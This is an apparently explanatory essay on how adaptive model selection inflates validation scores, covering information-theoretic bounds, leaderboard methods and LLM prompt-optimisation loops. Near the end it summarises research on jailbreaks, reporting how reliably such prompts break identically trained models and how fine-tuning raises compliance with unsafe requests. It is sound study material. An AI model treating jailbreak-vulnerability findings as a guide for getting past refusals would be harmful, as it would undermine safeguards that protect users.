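Picking the best of ten runs uses at most 3.32 bits of the information in their scores. Bayesian optimization uses the scores themselves, so changing any earlier score may change the settings for the next run.

Mania and colleagues counted the possible branches in this kind of search. A model tested on N items can get 0 to N of them right, so there are N + 1 possible scores. If a deterministic search tests one model per round and receives exact scores, it has k − 1 scores before round k and can reach at most (N + 1)^(k−1) different models in that round. With 500 emails, the limit in round ten is 501^9 models, or 80.7 bits.

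The count also limits how far measured accuracy can differ from true accuracy. The list of models that the search could reach does not depend on the validation emails, even though they determine which of those models she trains, so she can apply the union bound to the whole list. If she fixes ten models in advance, a standard inequality for averages guarantees with 95% probability that all ten measured accuracies will be within 7.7 points of the truth. If she chooses them one at a time using exact scores, the same method guarantees only that they will be within 24 points (own calculation). Mania and colleagues proved that the guarantee improves if many branches lead to similar models, but the searches they measured on real models were fixed in advance.

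The largest error in the measured accuracy of k models generally grows in proportion to √(log k / N) if the developer fixes the models in advance, but it can grow in proportion to √(k/N) if the search is adaptive. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, illustrates the difference with labels that are pure chance. An analyst scores k − 1 yes-or-no rules on N items, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The combined rule has a true accuracy of 50%, but on the same items it scores 55% if k is a tenth of N and 67% if k equals N.

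This analyst adapted only once, but that step used one bit from every score, which was whether the score was above 50%. With 500 items and 499 rules, there are 2^499 possible combined rules. The number of rounds is therefore a poor guide without knowing how much feedback each round uses. A developer who averages all the models that did well on the validation set can overfit it far more than one who keeps only the best model.

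Large errors of this kind seem to be rare in practice. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) reviews attempts to check whether years of reuse had led models to overfit popular image test sets. Researchers built new test sets by the original procedures and found error rates up to 10–15% higher. But models designed before the ImageNet test set existed showed a comparable change, so the new images were probably harder. A study of about a hundred machine-learning competitions avoided this problem by using fresh data from the original sources, and found little overfitting.

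### The Ladder

A developer can lower the number of branches by hiding most of the feedback. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a way to do this for public competitions, where participants submit models repeatedly and see their scores on a leaderboard. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the underlying idea the leaderboard principle, meaning that researchers care only whether a new model improves on the previous best.

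The Ladder keeps one number, the lowest error rate reported so far, and a fixed step size η. For each new model, it does the following:

1. It measures the model's error rate on the test items.
2. If this is lower than the reported best by more than η, it rounds the new error rate to the nearest multiple of η and reports it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, it repeats the old best and reveals nothing else about the new model.

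A participant sees the same number whether her model does slightly better or slightly worse than the record, so she cannot build on small differences that are due to luck.

Blum and Hardt bounded the error by counting the branches of the participant's search. The reported error rate can fall at most about 1/η times, and every other submission leaves it unchanged. A list of the submissions that lowered it, with the new values, is therefore enough to identify a branch. For t submissions, this list takes at most (1/η + 2) log2(4t/η) bits.

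Suppose the engineer tests a thousand models one after another on her 500 emails. The record starts at an error rate of 12% and cannot fall below 6%, and she sets η to one percentage point, so at most six submissions can change the record. The number of possible histories is then the number of ways to choose 6 objects out of 1,006. That is about 50 bits, whereas a thousand exact scores could carry up to 8,960 bits (own calculation).

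Even at 50 bits, the guarantee is weak for 500 emails, since the union bound over these histories allows errors of about 20 points, compared with 2 points for 50,000 emails, plus the step size in each case (own calculation). For k submissions and N test items, Blum and Hardt's bound on the leaderboard's error is proportional to (log(kN)/N)^(1/3). This grows slowly with k, whereas the error of a leaderboard that reports every score can grow in proportion to √k. They also proved that no method can do better than order √(log k / N). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the dependence on N from 1/N^(1/3) to 1/N^0.4 with a randomized version.

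Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its step size automatically. Its error stayed small under a deliberate attack on the leaderboard, while the usual method's error grew quickly with the number of submissions. On real submissions to a Kaggle contest, the two leaderboards did not differ significantly, but that contest had little overfitting to begin with.

*Climbing a shaky ladder* notes that hyperparameter tuning and adaptive early stopping are instances of the same problem, so a company could show its engineers validation scores only through the Ladder. This would make the winner's reported score more trustworthy. However, like a test on fresh emails, it would not protect against a flaw that tends to accompany real improvement.

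### The length of a recipe

Counting branches can greatly overstate the selection if many of them lead to the same result. After fifty rounds of tuning, an engineer may choose a learning rate that she could have written down before she started. Arora and Zhang therefore count the bits needed to describe the final result instead of the search that led to it.

"Rip van Winkle's Razor" defines the description length of a published model as the smallest number of bits in a written description from which a referee can reproduce the claimed result. The referee is informed, so he knows everything anyone knew about the field when researchers created the test set, but he is also unbiased, meaning he knows nothing discovered since. The name refers to a character in a story who sleeps for many years.

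The referee knows nothing about the test items, so the model he would build from a given description does not depend on them. A union bound over the 2^b possible descriptions of b bits shows that the gap between the true error and the error measured on N test items is at most of order √(b/N), however many models researchers tried.

The description has to explain any technique that was not yet familiar when the test set was created. For ImageNet's 2012 test set, "Train with momentum 0.9" is enough, because momentum was familiar by then. Researchers invented Batch Normalization later and may have adopted it because it did well on such tests, so the description has to spell it out, which takes about 100 bits.

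Arora and Zhang wrote descriptions of two well-known image classifiers and counted the bits in them. They counted English text as either one bit per character or ten bits per word, the latter assuming that a vocabulary of 875 words would suffice. They did this both with and without assuming that the referee knew AlexNet, an influential classifier whose design probably predates the test set. The error rates below are the share of images whose correct label was not among the model's first five guesses.

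| Model | Measured error | Description length, bits | Upper limit on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.49% | 426 to 1,032 | 7.39% to 9.49% |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29% | 362 to 980 | 8.08% to 10.35% |

With 50,000 test images, these limits are informative, although they allow a true error of up to about twice the measured error. The wide ranges come from the choice of counting rules and from the assumption about AlexNet.

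These counts leave out the seed. The referee starts from his own random weights, and Arora and Zhang count a method as reproducible only if it works for most starting weights. If a team had reported the best of a thousand seeds, the referee's run would usually fall short of the claimed score. The team would then have to claim a lower score or add the seed to the description, which it could do because the referee's vocabulary includes a command for setting a seed. Naming one of a thousand seeds takes 9.97 bits.

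A company ships one set of weights, so for the safety question it has to count the seed and the checkpoint as well. If the engineer tuned her settings over 100 runs and each run started from new weights, she can describe the shipped model by naming one of 1,000 combinations of settings and one of 100 seeds. That takes 16.6 bits, which is also the limit for searches that pass on only settings. A model with inherited weights can't be described this briefly, because reproducing it requires knowing which run won each round.

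### Loops that rewrite instructions

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured what happens when an adaptive search reuses a small validation set. Each round of their loops builds on the last winner. The loops change the written instructions given to a language model, not its weights, so the effects may differ in size for training runs.

In each round, a language model receives the current instruction and four examples of mistakes made with it, then writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a selection set, which serves as the validation set and stays the same in every round. Under greedy acceptance, the best version replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 held-out items. They call the difference between an instruction's two scores its inflation.

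The researchers registered five hypotheses before running their main study, which used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and eight seeds for each condition. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). After 20 rounds with 16 selection items, the final instruction's average inflation was 13 to 20 points, depending on the task and model. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points.

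| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger selection set increases the real gain | Yes on TREC, by 10.5 and 6.4 points for the two models; no clear effect on GSM8K |
| A larger selection set reduces inflation | Yes, by about 15 points in three of four settings; by 10.5 points on Banking77, just short of significance |
| With 16 items, greedy acceptance makes the instruction worse on Banking77 | No clear loss: −0.6 ± 0.7 points |
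| A rule calibrated on earlier runs beats greedy acceptance | No: 2.1 ± 1.1 points worse |
| Choosing on half the items and confirming on the other half beats greedy acceptance | No: 1.6 ± 1.2 points worse |

On Banking77, the loops with 16 items reported an average improvement of 12.5 points, although the instructions had not improved at all.

These loops also used far fewer branches than were available. Each round offers five options, the four new versions and the current instruction, so 20 rounds allow 5^20 possible histories, or 46.4 bits. But with 16 items on TREC, loops for the smaller model accepted fewer than three changes per run on average. A 20-round loop with at most three changes has 76,081 possible histories, or 16.2 bits (own calculation). The mistakes shown to the language model came from separate items, so the selection set affected the search only through the choice of winners.

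The instruction changed so few times partly because most new versions were no better than the current one. In runs where Hu and Tang scored every version on the held-out items, only 4 to 39% of the versions after the first round were improvements. The simple model in which every round adds the same independent gain fits such a search poorly.

Inflation also grew more slowly than the number of rounds. With 16 items, inflation relative to the starting instruction averaged 7.6 points over the first three rounds, 11.8 over the next seven and 13.6 over the last ten. Hu and Tang suggest that this may be partly due to lock-in, where a candidate that wins by luck blocks later ones.

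Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 80% but scored 88% on the selection set by luck. The search would reject a new version that has a true accuracy of 84% and scores 84%, even though the new version would usually score higher on fresh items. This error is less likely when the two instructions are similar, because the same lucky items probably raise both scores.

Some of the results fit this explanation. When a new version replaced an instruction that had already won on the same 16 items, its measured gain exceeded its real gain by 5.2 points on average. A model that assumes fresh items predicts an excess of 9.7 points. In a small earlier experiment on TREC, Hu and Tang drew new selection items in every round. These loops accepted 33 changes, compared with 16 in the loops that reused items, but more of the changes were harmful and the final gain was 14.4 points instead of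 21.3. Lock-in may have done more good than harm in this experiment by making the loop more cautious. However, the experiment had only three seeds, and the loops with fresh items also produced fewer usable versions per round. Hu and Tang do not claim to have shown that lock-in caused the difference.

The inflation persisted with newer models and other search methods. Qwen3.5-4B started from an already good instruction and used 16 items. In the four planned runs per task, the average reported gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, while the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0.

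GEPA is a program that evolves instructions by having a language model reflect on its failures. With 16 validation items, its scores implied a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, but the real gain was 19.2. A larger validation set made GEPA's reported gains more accurate but did not increase its real gains. One possible reason is that scoring an instruction on 16 items takes fewer tests, so GEPA could examine about ten times as many instructions for the same total number of tests.

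MIPROv2 uses Bayesian optimization to search a fixed list of 16 proposed instructions, so its final choice carries only about 4 bits of information however many trials it runs. Its real gain on TREC was 11.4 points with 256 validation items and 5.8 points with 16. On Banking77 with 16 validation items, it chose instructions that were 1.6 points worse than the original, although they appeared 5 points better in validation.

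### Testing each change and reporting the final score

*PACE* (2026) uses a stricter rule for accepting changes. It tests each new version against the current one on the same items and ignores items that both get right or both get wrong. In the published version of the test, a running total starts at 1, grows by half whenever only the new version is right, and halves whenever only the old one is. The loop accepts the new version once the total reaches 20. If the new version is no better than the old one, the chance of ever reaching 20 in that comparison is at most 5%, so the developer can check the total after every item and stop when she likes.

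This protects a single decision. Over 20 independent decisions, the chance of at least one false acceptance could be as high as 64% (own calculation). *PACE* states that it does not control errors over a whole run. It also tried a correction across rounds, but the correction was so conservative that it sometimes missed real improvements. Hu and Tang add that picking the best of four versions before the test, or reusing the items in later rounds, invalidates even the guarantee for one decision.

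They also compared acceptance rules on single decisions with fresh items. With 16 items, greedy acceptance lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points per decision, while the test from *PACE* raised it by 0.02. Always choosing the best option would have raised it by 1.40 points. The *PACE* test avoided harm mainly by accepting almost nothing, since it requires at least eight more wins than losses, which is rare with 16 items. The rule calibrated on earlier runs raised true accuracy by 0.28 points per decision, but it did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs with reused items.

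Correcting the reported gain is easier than improving the search. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the final one on 64 items that the search had never used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 items uses on its candidates. The new scores removed the average bias and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as a typical gain in their runs, and measuring gains of a few points would take several hundred items.

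Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a more elaborate report called SIREN. After the search, the developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a new set of items. She repeatedly splits these items in two, uses one part to weight the candidates and the other to measure their weighted average score, and averages the results over the splits. The method also gives confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in the weights. Its guarantees treat the completed search as fixed, so they do not describe how results would vary if she reran the whole search.

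The choice of weights affects what SIREN measures. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues make each weight proportional to e raised to the candidate's score, which lies between 0 and 1. A candidate that scores 93% then gets only 3% more weight than one that scores 90%, and the result is close to the plain average of the shortlist (own calculation). A developer who intends to ship the highest scorer would need a rule that puts nearly all the weight on it. The proofs require the weights to change smoothly with the scores, so they cover picking the highest scorer only under a further condition, such as a clear gap between it and the rest.

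## Bounding selection by the information the choice uses

Counting branches gives equal weight to a path the search almost never takes and one it takes every time. If one candidate is clearly better than the rest, the engineer would pick it on any new set of validation emails, however many others she had trained, so her choice owes little to luck. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, used this observation to bound the winner's curse.

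### The Russo–Zou bound

Keep the candidates fixed and imagine that the engineer draws 500 new emails many times over, scoring every candidate and making her choice each time. Let J be the candidate she chooses, Y the list of all scores, Y_J the score of her choice and T_J its true quality. Then

|average of (Y_J − T_J)| ≤ σ√(2 I(J; Y)).

I(J; Y) is the mutual information between the choice and the scores, in nats. It is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent. Since the candidates are fixed, the scores vary only with the random sample of emails, so I(J; Y) measures how much the choice depends on that sample.

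The parameter σ measures how much a single score varies by chance. A variable X with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if the average of e^(λX) is at most e^(λ²σ²/2) for every number λ, so its tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation σ. For a candidate with 90% accuracy on 500 emails, a formula that Russo and Zou cite gives σ = 1.91 points. The examples below use the normal approximation, which sets σ to the ordinary standard error of 1.34 points.

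The proof compares the distribution of each candidate's score when the developer chooses it with the distribution of that score overall. For one candidate, let Δ be the difference between the two means and D the KL divergence between the two distributions. By a standard inequality, D is at least λΔ − λ²σ²/2 for every λ. Setting λ = Δ/σ² maximizes this expression and gives D ≥ Δ²/(2σ²), or Δ ≤ σ√(2D). Raising a score by one standard error on average therefore requires a divergence of at least half a nat. The average of D over the candidates she might choose is at most I, and the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, which gives the bound.

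The bound holds for any rule for choosing among the candidates, even when their scores are correlated. It also holds for adaptive searches if the list includes every model the search could have reached.

### When the information is small

Mutual information is at most the entropy of the choice,

H(J) = p₁ log(1/p₁) + … + p_n log(1/p_n),

where p_j is the probability that she picks candidate j. Entropy is largest when all n candidates are equally likely winners, and then it equals log n. For a thousand equally good candidates with independent errors, the bound is 3.72 standard errors and the actual inflation is 3.24.

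If one of the thousand is better than the others by four standard errors, it is selected 76% of the time. The entropy of the choice falls from 6.91 to 2.18 nats, and the bound falls to 2.1 standard errors. The actual inflation is about 1.1 standard errors (own calculation). Russo and Zou simulated this setting for advantages of one to four standard errors and found that the bound and the inflation fell together.

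The information is zero if the engineer chooses a model using one set of emails and reports its score on another. It is also zero if she chooses the fastest model and speed doesn't depend on which emails she drew.

A large I does not prove that the score is inflated. If a developer used the last digits of one candidate's score to pick among the others, the choice would carry almost log n nats of information about the scores, but the winner's score would be unbiased if the candidates' errors were independent. For the highest of several independent normal scores, Russo and Zou proved that the average squared error is at least (H/8 − 2.5) times the squared standard error. This lower limit is positive only if H exceeds 20 nats, which takes about 485 million candidates (own calculation), so only the upper limit is useful in practice.

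### An effective number from the entropy

The exponential of the entropy, exp(H), is the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy, and it serves as an effective number of draws for score inflation. Suppose the engineer has 100 candidates and knows how often each would score highest on new sets of 500 emails.

| Candidate | How often it wins | Contribution to the entropy, nats |
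|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.37 |
| B | 30% | 0.36 |
| C | 20% | 0.32 |
| D | 8% | 0.20 |
| The other 96, equally often | 2% in total | 0.17 |
| Total | 100% | 1.42 |

The entropy is 1.42 nats (2.05 bits), compared with 6.64 bits for 100 equally likely winners, so the effective number is exp(1.42), or 4.1. The limit on average inflation falls from 4.1 points to 2.3 (own calculation). The 96 candidates that almost never win still add 12% of the entropy, because an unlikely win carries more information than a likely one.

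Nearly identical candidates can make exp(H) far too high. Suppose instead that the 100 candidates are 25 late checkpoints from each of four equally good runs. Tiny differences decide which checkpoint in a run scores highest, so all 100 may be selected about equally often, which would make exp(H) about 100. But the 25 scores from each run are nearly identical, so choosing the best of them gains little from luck.

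The remedy is to count near-copies as one and add a small allowance for the differences between them (own derivation). The developer picks a representative checkpoint from each run in advance. The winner's score is then its run's representative score plus the difference between the two, and the Russo–Zou bound applies to each part. The choice among four runs has an entropy of at most log 4, which limits inflation from the first part to 2.2 points. If the errors of a checkpoint and its representative have a correlation of 0.99, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.19 points, and choosing among all 100 checkpoints adds at most 0.6 points. The combined bound is 2.8 points instead of 4.1.

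*Chaining Mutual Information and Tightening Generalization Bounds* (2018) develops this into a general method by grouping the possible choices more and more finely and adding up one such term for each level of grouping.

### Estimating the entropy by resampling

The engineer cannot draw thousands of new validation sets, but she can simulate them with the bootstrap. She draws 500 emails with replacement from the 500 she has, recomputes every candidate's score from her table of ones and zeros, and records the winner. After several thousand repetitions, she estimates H from how often each candidate won. Russo and Zou estimated information this way for a procedure that selects regression variables.

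The bootstrap estimate tends to be too low when candidates are close in quality. The resampled scores vary around the observed scores, which already include the luck of the original emails, so the lucky winner keeps its advantage in every resample. For a thousand equally good candidates with independent errors, the true entropy is 6.91 nats, but the bootstrap would give about 4.1 on average, an effective number of roughly 60. The resulting limit on inflation is 2.9 standard errors, below the actual inflation of 3.24 (own calculation), so a developer who relied on the plain bootstrap could report a false limit.

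*Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) shows that the ordinary bootstrap can be inconsistent for rankings, so its error may not vanish as the data grow. Drawing fewer items in each resample can correct this, but the analyst has to decide how many. The engineer could instead use the reliability R. If she multiplies each score's difference from the average by √R, the adjusted scores have about the same spread as the true qualities, and she can add simulated errors of the right size and correlation to them (own derivation). This requires a good estimate of R.

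A thousand resamples can produce at most a thousand different winners, so the estimate cannot exceed log 1,000 even if the developer has a million candidates. She can also rerun only choices that she can write down as rules. If a colleague's impression settled the choice, or if the scores determined which models she trained, she would have to consult the colleague or train the models again to rerun it.

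An outsider who sees only the winner's score can't bound selection this way. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) studies this case with a method that, like the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed failure probability by n, the number of hidden candidates. The paper shows that this correction is valid for any selection rule and that no smaller one is enough in the worst case. Readers who have only the best score therefore need the full log n term. Reducing it requires the losers' scores, the gaps between them and the winner, or a test set reserved in advance.

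### Adding information over rounds

By the chain rule, the total information about the scores from an adaptive search is the sum of the new information in each round's feedback, given the earlier feedback. If the engineer sees only which candidate won each round, each term in the sum is at most the entropy of that round's pick, given the earlier picks.

With ten options in each of ten rounds, the total is at most 10 log₂ 10, or 33.2 bits, the same figure that counting branches gives. That would allow an average inflation of up to 9.1 points on 500 emails. If new emails could only switch her choice between two options in each round, the total is 10 bits and the limit is 5.0 points (own calculation).

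In Hu and Tang's instruction-rewriting loops on TREC with 16 items, the smaller model kept the current instruction in at least 85% of rounds, which limits the entropy to 18.2 bits. A score on 16 items has a σ of up to 12.5 points, so the bound allows an average inflation of 63 points (own calculation), far above the 13 to 20 points in the experiments. The bound holds but is of little use here, probably because successive instructions lead to many of the same mistakes and because some changes were selected for real improvements.

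### Limiting and randomizing the feedback

The chain rule suggests limiting the total information revealed about the validation set. The developer decides how much inflation she can tolerate, converts it into nats and stops using the validation set once the rounds have revealed that much. She can run more rounds if each one reveals less. As Smith notes, a result that fits into k bits cannot reveal more than k bits about the data, which is why the Ladder works.

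Adding noise to each score has a similar effect. If the noise is normal and as large as the score's own standard error, each score carries at most half a bit of information, whereas an exact score could carry several bits. Russo and Zou proved that, for normally distributed scores, if the noise increases slowly over the search, the error after k rounds grows at most in proportion to k^(1/4). After 10,000 rounds, k^(1/4) is 10, compared with 100 for the √k growth that exact scores allow.

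Blanc (2024), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, showed that the developer need not add noise if each question uses a small random part of the data. A question that uses w of N items and has r possible answers adds at most 4w(r − 1)/N nats to the information. Suppose the engineer compares two candidates on 10 randomly drawn emails out of 500 and sees only which did better, with ties counted as a win for the current model. Each comparison adds at most 0.08 nats, so 100 comparisons add at most 8 nats, compared with 69 if each revealed a full bit (own calculation). However, ten emails are a poor basis for comparing two good models.

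The final choice can also be partly random. If the engineer picks at random from the ten highest scorers out of a thousand, the information falls from log 1,000 to log 100. If all the candidates are equally good, the average inflation falls from 3.24 to about 2.64 standard errors (own calculation). Russo and Zou simulated a smoother version, in which the probability of choosing a candidate rises exponentially with its score. When the good candidates stood out clearly, random selection was about as accurate as taking the highest scores and had less inflation. When they stood out only moderately, random selection picked fewer good candidates.

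### Max-information

Mutual information is an average, so the limits it gives on the chance of rare events are weak. Suppose the engineer's company will replace its current model only if the winner's score would be a one-in-a-million result for a candidate no better than that model. With 2.05 bits of mutual information, Smith's general limit on the chance that a candidate no better than the current model wins with such a score is 15% (own calculation).

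*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) introduced max-information, a worst-case measure of the information between the validation set and the choice, along with an approximate form. If the max-information is k bits, any event involving both is at most 2^k times as likely as it would be if the engineer had made her choice on other data. The approximate form adds a probability β to this bound.

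Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*, used max-information to correct p-values. To keep the chance of a false claim at α, the developer should accept only p-values below (α − β)/2^k. In the example with four likely winners, the engineer can set β to 2%, the chance that one of the other 96 wins. The least likely of the four wins 8% of the time, so 2^k is 1/0.08, or 12.5. For α = 5%, the threshold is 0.0024, compared with 0.0005 under the Bonferroni correction for 100 candidates (own calculation). This method requires knowing how often each candidate would win, which the bootstrap can estimate but not guarantee.

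Without the allowance β, max-information rises without limit as one candidate pulls ahead of the rest, even though the inflation falls, as Russo and Zou pointed out. In the same example, each of the 96 unlikely candidates wins about once in 4,800 validation sets, so the max-information without β is 12.2 bits, more than the 9.97 bits for a thousand equally likely winners.

A developer who doesn't know these probabilities can bound max-information in advance through differential privacy. A procedure is differentially private if, when any one validation item is replaced, the new probability of any result is at most e^ε times the old one, plus a small probability δ. Rogers and colleagues give a bound for δ = 0 that doesn't depend on the number of candidates. With ε = 0.1 for the whole search, 500 independently drawn emails and β = 1%, this bound is 8.9 bits (own calculation).

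Rogers and colleagues extended the result to δ above zero, which allows more accurate feedback, but only for independently drawn items. The private step then has to come first, because after the developer has seen another result, the items may no longer be independent given what she knows. They constructed an example of the reverse order, in which a short answer and the private step after it together reveal the entire dataset.

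### Selection on real differences

All these quantities measure how much the choice depends on which validation items happened to be sampled. They bound score inflation, and they can be near zero even when the developer selects strongly on real differences between models.

For n candidates drawn independently from the same base distribution, the earlier rough split of log n between quality and luck becomes exact when we measure both parts as information (own derivation). Over many repeated searches, each candidate is equally likely to win, so the entropy of the choice is log n. It splits into the information that the choice carries about the candidates' true qualities and the entropy that remains once those qualities are fixed. The second part is what the Russo–Zou bound uses:

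log n = information about quality + information about luck.

If the scores are exact, the second part, luck, is zero and all of log n is selection on quality. The first part, quality, is zero if all candidates are equally good. For a thousand independent candidates with a reliability of 0.1, as in the engineer's search with 500 emails, about 0.8 bits are selection on quality and 9.2 are luck (own calculation). The earlier figure of 2.0 bits for quality is higher because it was calculated to match the winner's true lead, not the information.

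Russo and Zou also proved that the KL divergence between the winner's reported score and its score on fresh data is at most I. This bound compares the chosen model's scores on old and new items, but a safety argument needs to compare the shipped model with one chosen at random. Suppose one of a thousand candidates has a dangerous flaw and is also ten points more accurate than the rest. It would win on practically any set of 500 emails, so the entropy of the choice is close to zero and the winner's score is hardly inflated. Yet choosing by score makes the shipped model about a thousand times as likely to have the flaw as a model picked at random.

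## Selection on properties the developer did not measure

In that example the flaw came with a large gain in accuracy, but most traits that the validation score doesn't measure are less strongly correlated with it. How far selection shifts such a trait depends on how strong the correlation is among ordinary models and whether it stays the same among exceptional ones.

### Traits that vary with the score

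Let Y be a candidate's validation score and Z an unmeasured trait, such as how often the model marks emails from new customers as not urgent. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and assume that they are jointly normal with correlation r. Then

Z = rY + √(1 − r²) × (a part unrelated to the score).

Choosing by score does not affect the part of the trait unrelated to the score, which still averages zero among winners. The winner's trait therefore averages r E(n), where E(n) is how far the winning score is above the mean, on average. The variance of the winner's trait is 1 − r² plus r² times the variance of the winning score. Pham (2020) uses these formulas to search large collections quickly in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, and credits them to David and Galambos.

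Shifting a normal distribution by d standard deviations, with no change in width, produces a KL divergence of d²/2 nats. Here d is r E(n), and E(n) is roughly √(2 log n), so

KL divergence of the trait ≈ r² log n.

With r = 0.3 and a thousand candidates, the rule gives 0.90 bits. Using the exact lead of 3.24 and the slightly smaller variance gives about 0.7 bits, out of a maximum of 9.97. The table gives the corresponding figures for two other correlations (own calculation).

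| Correlation r | Average shift of the trait, standard deviations | Rule r² log n, bits | KL divergence, bits | Increase in the chance of a trait above 4 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 3.5 times |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.7 | 25 times |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 2.49 | 1.9 | 110 times |

The probability of extreme traits again changes much more than the average. 0.7 bits corresponds to a factor of 1.6, but a trait four standard deviations above average becomes 25 times as likely.

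For jointly normal variables, r² is also a strict limit. Makur and Zheng (2015) prove in *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* that the share of a KL divergence that passes from one such variable to another cannot exceed their squared maximal correlation. Maximal correlation is the highest correlation obtainable by transforming the two variables, and *Communication for Generating Correlation* (2019) notes that it equals the ordinary correlation when they are jointly normal. Any rule that picks from a thousand independent candidates by score alone can therefore move a trait with r = 0.3 by at most 0.09 × 8.52, or 0.77 bits.

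The r in these formulas is the trait's correlation with the measured score, which noise in the score lowers. If a trait is related to true quality but not to the noise, its correlation with the score equals its correlation with true quality times √R, where R is the score's reliability (own derivation). The engineer's scores have a reliability of 0.1, so no such trait can have a correlation above 0.32 with them.

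### A rare defect that raises scores

Suppose one model in 100,000 has a defect that adds six standard deviations to its score. Among 1,000 independent candidates, the chance that at least one has the defect is 0.995%. When one does, it is nearly always selected, because the best of the others typically scores only about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The shipped model therefore has the defect with probability 0.99%, which is 990 times the base rate and close to the maximum possible factor of n = 1,000 (own calculation).

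The correlation between the defect and the score is 0.019, so the r² rule would put the effect at 0.004 bits. The actual KL divergence for the defect is larger, at 0.08 bits, but still looks negligible because 99% of searches contain no defective model.

The engineer couldn't find this defect by measuring correlations. A correlation estimated from a thousand candidates has a standard error of about 0.03, and 99 out of 100 searches would include no defective candidate. Only the highest scores are informative about the defect. If she replaced each score with a yes or no for whether it is more than five standard deviations above average, the correlation with the defect would be 0.90 (own calculation). But only about nine models in a million score that high, and about eight of those have the defect.

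Maximal correlation would detect the link, since it considers every such transformation, but outside the normal case its square is no longer a limit on the share passed on. Erkip and Cover had claimed that it was in a result about mutual information. *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality* (2013) disproved the claim with a counterexample in which one variable takes two equally likely values. For variables with finitely many values, Makur and Zheng proved that the share passed on is at most the squared maximal correlation divided by the probability of the rarest input value. When the input is a validation score and the rarest value is a very high score, that limit is usually above 100% and rules nothing out. Their calculations for yes-or-no variables confirm that the share can far exceed the squared maximal correlation when one value is rare.

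A developer can therefore use r² log n only for the average drift of a trait that varies smoothly among the candidates, while the limit for a rare defect is still log n.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

The clearest early evidence that validation scores can miss large differences between models comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019). They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the MNLI development set stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose models that rely on shared words instead of grammar. On items testing whether a model recognizes that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

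All 100 runs started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among them: models that used grammar and did relatively well on part of HANS, and models that treated sentences as bags of words and failed badly. It also reports a finding by Juneja and co-authors that the groups occupy separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of good weights with worse weights between them. A bell curve with one correlation is a poor description of a trait that divides models into types like this. Testing a handful of runs on HANS would have revealed both types because both were common, but a sample that small would not reveal the rare defect in the two-type example.

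A training procedure can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and co-authors (2022) called this general problem underspecification. They found that models that differed only in their seed also differed in individual predictions and on measures of bias. Jordan's ImageNet networks are another example, since their accuracy varied far more on drawings than on photographs.

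A developer can also choose the wrong model by scoring candidates before processing them further. Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, trained image classifiers on labels of which about 40% were wrong. Between epochs 5 and 50, the individual networks got worse, but networks made by averaging the weights from all epochs so far kept improving. A developer who picked the best single checkpoint and averaged afterwards would have stopped training far too early. On satellite images, combining several runs and averaging their weights gave an error rate of 37.95% when the researchers chose by scores measured before this processing, and 34.93% when they chose by scores measured after it.

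### Safety behaviour across seeds and checkpoints

Recent studies have measured the same kind of variation in how language models handle harmful requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of ordinary instructions. They used five seeds per setting, saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each checkpoint fulfilled. Fine-tuning made every model less safe, by an amount that depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap is due to chance in the models' answers.

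In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger, nested experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to stop the model from refusing. They started with 75 one-billion-parameter models, pretrained on 25 datasets with three seeds each. They then gave each model the same safety training with two further seeds, producing 150 models. Each of these answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

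For each pair of models, they computed the correlation across prompts between the two models' rates of failing to refuse, and corrected it for sampling noise.

| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates | Chance that a prompt which reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

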